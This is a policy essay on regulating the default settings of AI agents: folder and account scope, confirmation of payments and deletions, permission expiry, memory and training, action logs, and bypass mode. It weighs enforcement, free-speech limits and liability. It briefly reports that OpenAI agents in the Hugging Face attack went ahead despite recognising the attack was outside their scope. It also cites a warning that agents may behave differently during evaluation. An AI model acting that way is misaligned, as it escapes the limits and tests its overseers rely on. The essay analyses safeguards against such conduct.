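Users would have to make more choices, and an agent might do a job badly because it couldn't see a relevant file. The rule would also favour platforms, because Apple and Google can build file selection into their operating systems, and an email service decides whether an outside agent can request one month of mail or must request all of it. A provider could technically comply but still get broad access by suggesting "entire computer" as the first folder, or by counting ten years of mail as one account.

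For coding agents, the project folder is a natural limit on access. At work, an administrator should set the maximum access an agent can have, and IMDA suggests that employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

### Confirmation and expiry

A rule on irreversible actions could require a person to confirm the amount before an agent makes a payment, the item before it permanently deletes data, and the audience before it publishes anything. To test compliance, an inspector would need a test shop, some disposable files and a test account. The inspector would also have to verify that a person, not a model, gave each approval.

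The rule would prevent some of the most serious losses, but it would not have protected Matt Robb, because a private message to a buyer isn't a publication. Singapore's list would have protected him because it covers all messages, but it would also require approval for routine replies such as "Thanks, see you at six". It would be better to add a rule that requires confirmation before an agent accepts an offer or gives personal details to someone new.

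The burden of confirmation prompts depends heavily on the product. A shopping assistant might make three purchases a week, but a coding agent can delete hundreds of temporary files in an afternoon, and few people would read that many prompts carefully. For developer tools, the rule should therefore also accept a tested form of automatic review or a reliable way to restore deleted files. A company that pays 1,000 invoices a day could confirm only large payments and payments to new suppliers.

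Requiring customers to confirm an agent's purchases would benefit companies that already store their cards, because those customers could confirm with one tap, while a competitor might have to send them to another page. A provider could also follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose by combining 12 purchases in one vague prompt, or by putting "always allow" next to "allow once".

A rule on expiry could read: "A permission must lapse after 90 days without use, and users must be able to see and withdraw all their permissions on one page." An inspector could check the first part by moving a test device's clock forward, and the second by withdrawing a permission during a task. The Five Eyes agencies warn that if a system checks permissions only when it starts, an attacker may be able to use a permission that should no longer apply.

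If every permission expired monthly, someone with eight connected services would face 96 renewals a year and would probably stop reading them. Ending only unused permissions would avoid most of these requests, but it wouldn't have helped Robb, who was still using his. Permission to spend money or share personal details could instead end with each task. Users would need a way to set longer periods for regular payments such as rent, and owners of unattended agents would need the same for scheduled work.

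Operating system makers would gain a small advantage, because they can list the permissions of every agent on a device, while an agent provider can list only those of its own agents. Providers could undermine the rule by offering to renew all permissions with one tap. They could also end an agent's access but keep copies of what it had read, so the rule would need to cover those copies too.

### Memory, training and records

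A rule on stored data could require two separate settings, both off by default: one that lets an agent keep personal information after a task, and one that lets the information be used to train models. They need to be separate because memory mainly helps the user, while training mainly helps the provider.

An inspector could easily test an agent's memory by telling it their shoe size, then asking for it in a new session. But an outsider cannot see whether a company trains its models on someone's mail, so the regulator would need the power to examine company records.

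Turning off memory and training on users' data by default would limit what a later breach or prompt injection could reveal. Without memory, users would have to repeat their preferences, so many would reasonably turn it on. Restricting training could favour large companies that have already collected data from millions of people. A provider could evade the rule by calling memory "personalisation", or by keeping full transcripts for vaguely defined safety purposes.

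The rule would matter most for consumers, because business contracts often already prohibit training on customers' data. Coding agents commonly keep notes in a project file that the user can read and delete, so there is little reason to treat that file as hidden memory.

A record of an agent's actions protects users without restricting what the agent can do. The rule could read: "An agent must record its actions on outside systems in a log it cannot alter, and must show the log to the user on request." An inspector could have the agent carry out 50 known actions, compare them with the log, and then tell the agent to erase an entry to check whether it can.

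Many organisations lack such a record. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed their data and systems, but only 49% could audit every action an agent took.

A record of the agent's actions wouldn't prevent the first mistake, but it could help someone get a refund and avoid a second. It would cost little to store. Thieves could want a list of someone's purchases and contacts, so the record should include the action, time and recipient but usually leave out the contents of messages. Requiring this record would have little effect on competition.

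A provider could technically comply with a logging requirement but defeat its purpose by producing thousands of technical entries, or by letting the agent write its own summary. Consumers need a short list they can understand, while developers need a full history of commands. Employers also need a full history, but the law should limit how far they can use it to monitor staff.

### Bypass mode

The last rule could read: "An agent must not start in bypass mode unless the user or administrator has chosen it." An inspector would install a new copy and give it a harmless command that looks dangerous enough to trigger a check. The inspector should also test copies that hosting companies preinstall.

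Regulators could require that agents ship with bypass mode turned off. This would prevent people from running an agent without any checks simply because they never opened the settings. The burden would be small, because developers who wanted bypass mode, often with good reason, for unattended agents in disposable sandboxes could still select it in their own configuration files, as could anyone else.

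Claude Code already complies with such a rule, but OpenClaw's default in May 2026 would not have. The rule would favour companies that already have a good reviewer or sandbox. Other providers could add a reviewer that approves everything, or a first screen that recommends full access. To prevent reviewers that approve everything, the law would need to define what counts as a real check.

### How the seven rules compare

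| Default | Checking | Cost to users | Favours | Where products differ | Case for requiring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login for remote access | Easy | Very low | Hardly anyone | Little difference | Strong |
| Only selected folders and accounts | Easy for folders, harder within a mailbox | Moderate | Platforms | Administrators set the limit at work | Strong for folders and whole accounts, weaker within an account |
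| Confirmation of irreversible actions | Fairly easy | Low for shopping, high for coding | Companies with stored cards | Thresholds at work; tested review or undo for developers | Strong for consumer payments, weak for routine coding |
| Expiry and withdrawal on one page | Easy | Low if only unused permissions lapse | Operating system makers | Scheduled work needs longer permissions | Strong |
| Memory and training off | Easy for memory, hard for training | Moderate for memory, very low for training | Companies that already have data | Matters most for consumers | Moderate for memory, strong for training |
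| Record of actions on | Easy | Low | Hardly anyone | Short list for consumers, full history for others | Strong |
| Bypass mode never preset | Easy, except for judging a reviewer | Very low | Companies with a good reviewer or sandbox | Unattended agents need explicit configuration | Strong |

If restrictive defaults meant that new users had to answer questions about folders, accounts, payments, memory and training before doing anything, they might accept everything without reading it. Most of these settings can stay off until a task requires them, and the agent never needs to ask about training.

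### Naming a setting or a result

These rules mostly specify settings. A regulator could instead require a result, such as a default that stops at least 80% of dangerous actions in an independent test. It would also need to limit how many harmless actions the default blocks. Providers could then choose between prompts, a sandbox and automatic review. Lauren Willis has argued for a similar approach in consumer law, where companies would have to show that their customers understood what they were buying.

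This would make it much harder to comply in form only, but the test would have to include many actions. Suppose an agent stops 78% of dangerous actions, just below the required 80%. In a test of 200 independent actions, it would pass by luck more than a quarter of the time. With 2,000 actions, it would pass less than 2% of the time.

The choice of test cases could matter even more. Automatic reviewers did much worse when users left the limits of a task unstated, so a test of precise requests would overstate their performance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that small changes in wording can change the results. A regulator would need to keep some cases secret, replace them regularly and run each one several times. To test a default that relied on prompts, the regulator would also have to recruit people to answer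 them.

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office would be the obvious body to enforce required defaults. The July amendments gave it sole power to enforce the AI Act against many systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include Claude Code and Codex. It can inspect companies and recover its costs when it finds a breach. But the Act sets no minimum share of dangerous actions that an agent must stop, so the office would need a new law or standard before it could enforce one.

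Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise that regulating agents requires. A regulator could have independent laboratories do the testing and charge providers for it, but the regulator should choose the laboratory so that providers can't pick a lenient one. Small companies and volunteers might not be able to afford the tests.

A fixed setting is easier to check but can become outdated. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and many of its high-risk duties will take effect more than six and a half years later. Anthropic introduced automatic review in Claude Code and made it the default on three plans less than five months later. A law that required a prompt for every action would have become outdated in that time, though one that required a login would not have.

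Regulators could therefore require a specific setting where a better alternative is unlikely, as with logins, withdrawal of permissions and records. For confirmation, they could accept a tested result in place of the required setting. Details such as the 90-day limit would be easier to update if they were in a technical standard.

### The free-speech objection in the United States

American providers could challenge these rules under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. The most relevant case is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which a trade association of internet companies challenged SB 976, a California law from 2024. The law requires social media companies to give children's accounts certain default settings that only a parent can change, such as making the account private and hiding the number of likes on posts.

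In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit found that California's rule on likes was probably unconstitutional, because it targeted particular content and the state hadn't shown that it was the least restrictive way to protect children. The court left the private-account rule in place because that rule applied regardless of what children posted. The court was deciding only whether to block the rules during the lawsuit, so neither finding was final.

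Most of the seven rules resemble the private-account default. A login requirement or an expiry date applies regardless of what message an agent sends. A law that dictated the wording of prompts, or stopped providers from recommending wider access, would be easier to challenge. Requiring confirmation before an agent publishes something would also delay the user's own speech, although the user could turn confirmation off.

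The comparison has limits, because California was protecting children and courts may be less willing to accept similar rules for adults. Volunteers who publish agents could also argue that such a law restricts their speech, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. But the court also recognised that the government has more power to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

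### Arguments for and against a mandate

Supporters of mandates argue that an agent's permissions are easier to observe than its intelligence. Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, proposes in Common Dreams stricter duties for agents with more authority. He argues that regulators might debate for years whether a model has reached human-level performance, but a system "either can or cannot reach a protected database".

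Tsipursky's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators found that OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned scope but went ahead, which is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model. However, the agents used an unreleased research model, so a rule about the default settings of products on sale would not have applied to them.

Evidence also suggests that organisations don't restrict agents enough voluntarily. In the survey Zorz describes, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Only about a quarter said that defining what an agent may do was one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio said organisations plan to restrict agents once they understand them better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio benefits from such concerns, but the explanation fits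 the evidence that people tend to leave settings alone.

The best objection is that strict permissions can backfire. Parkinson and colleagues argue that strict permissions shift the burden to users, who then tend to approve broad increases in access to get their work done. A very strict default could therefore leave people more exposed than a moderate one. Gardhouse and colleagues add that close oversight can be expensive and can defeat the purpose of an agent that works by itself.

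These objections apply mainly to folder selection and frequent confirmation. They are much weaker against logins, records and a page for withdrawing permissions, because these rarely interrupt a task.

### Liability, procurement and disclosure

Making providers liable for losses would let them choose their own defaults and change them quickly. Suppose an agent has a million users, and each year one in 10,000 loses $500 because the agent pays the wrong person. Refunding them would cost the provider $50,000 a year. If confirmation prompts drove away 1% of users, each worth $100 a year, the provider would lose $1 million a year, so it would be sensible to leave the prompts out and pay the refunds.

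That may be a good outcome for small payments, if refunds are prompt and complete. It works less well for leaks of private data, which people may never discover. To prove a claim, a user would also need a reliable record of what the agent did, so liability would work better alongside the rule on records.

Governments and large employers could also demand safer defaults when they buy agents. IMDA advises organisations to check whether a product offers limited credentials, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its actions. If it doesn't, IMDA advises them to consider another product or restrict what the agent can reach. Buyers can update such requirements with each contract. A government also generally has more freedom to set terms for its own purchases than to regulate everyone else's. But consumers would benefit only if providers used the same defaults in the products they sell to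 the public.

Disclosure would be the easiest duty to introduce, but experience with OpenClaw's warnings suggests it would do little for ordinary users. It could do more for regulators, researchers and large buyers. For example, regulators could require providers to publish how many sessions run in bypass mode and how often users widen access, which would show whether people were keeping the protective defaults.
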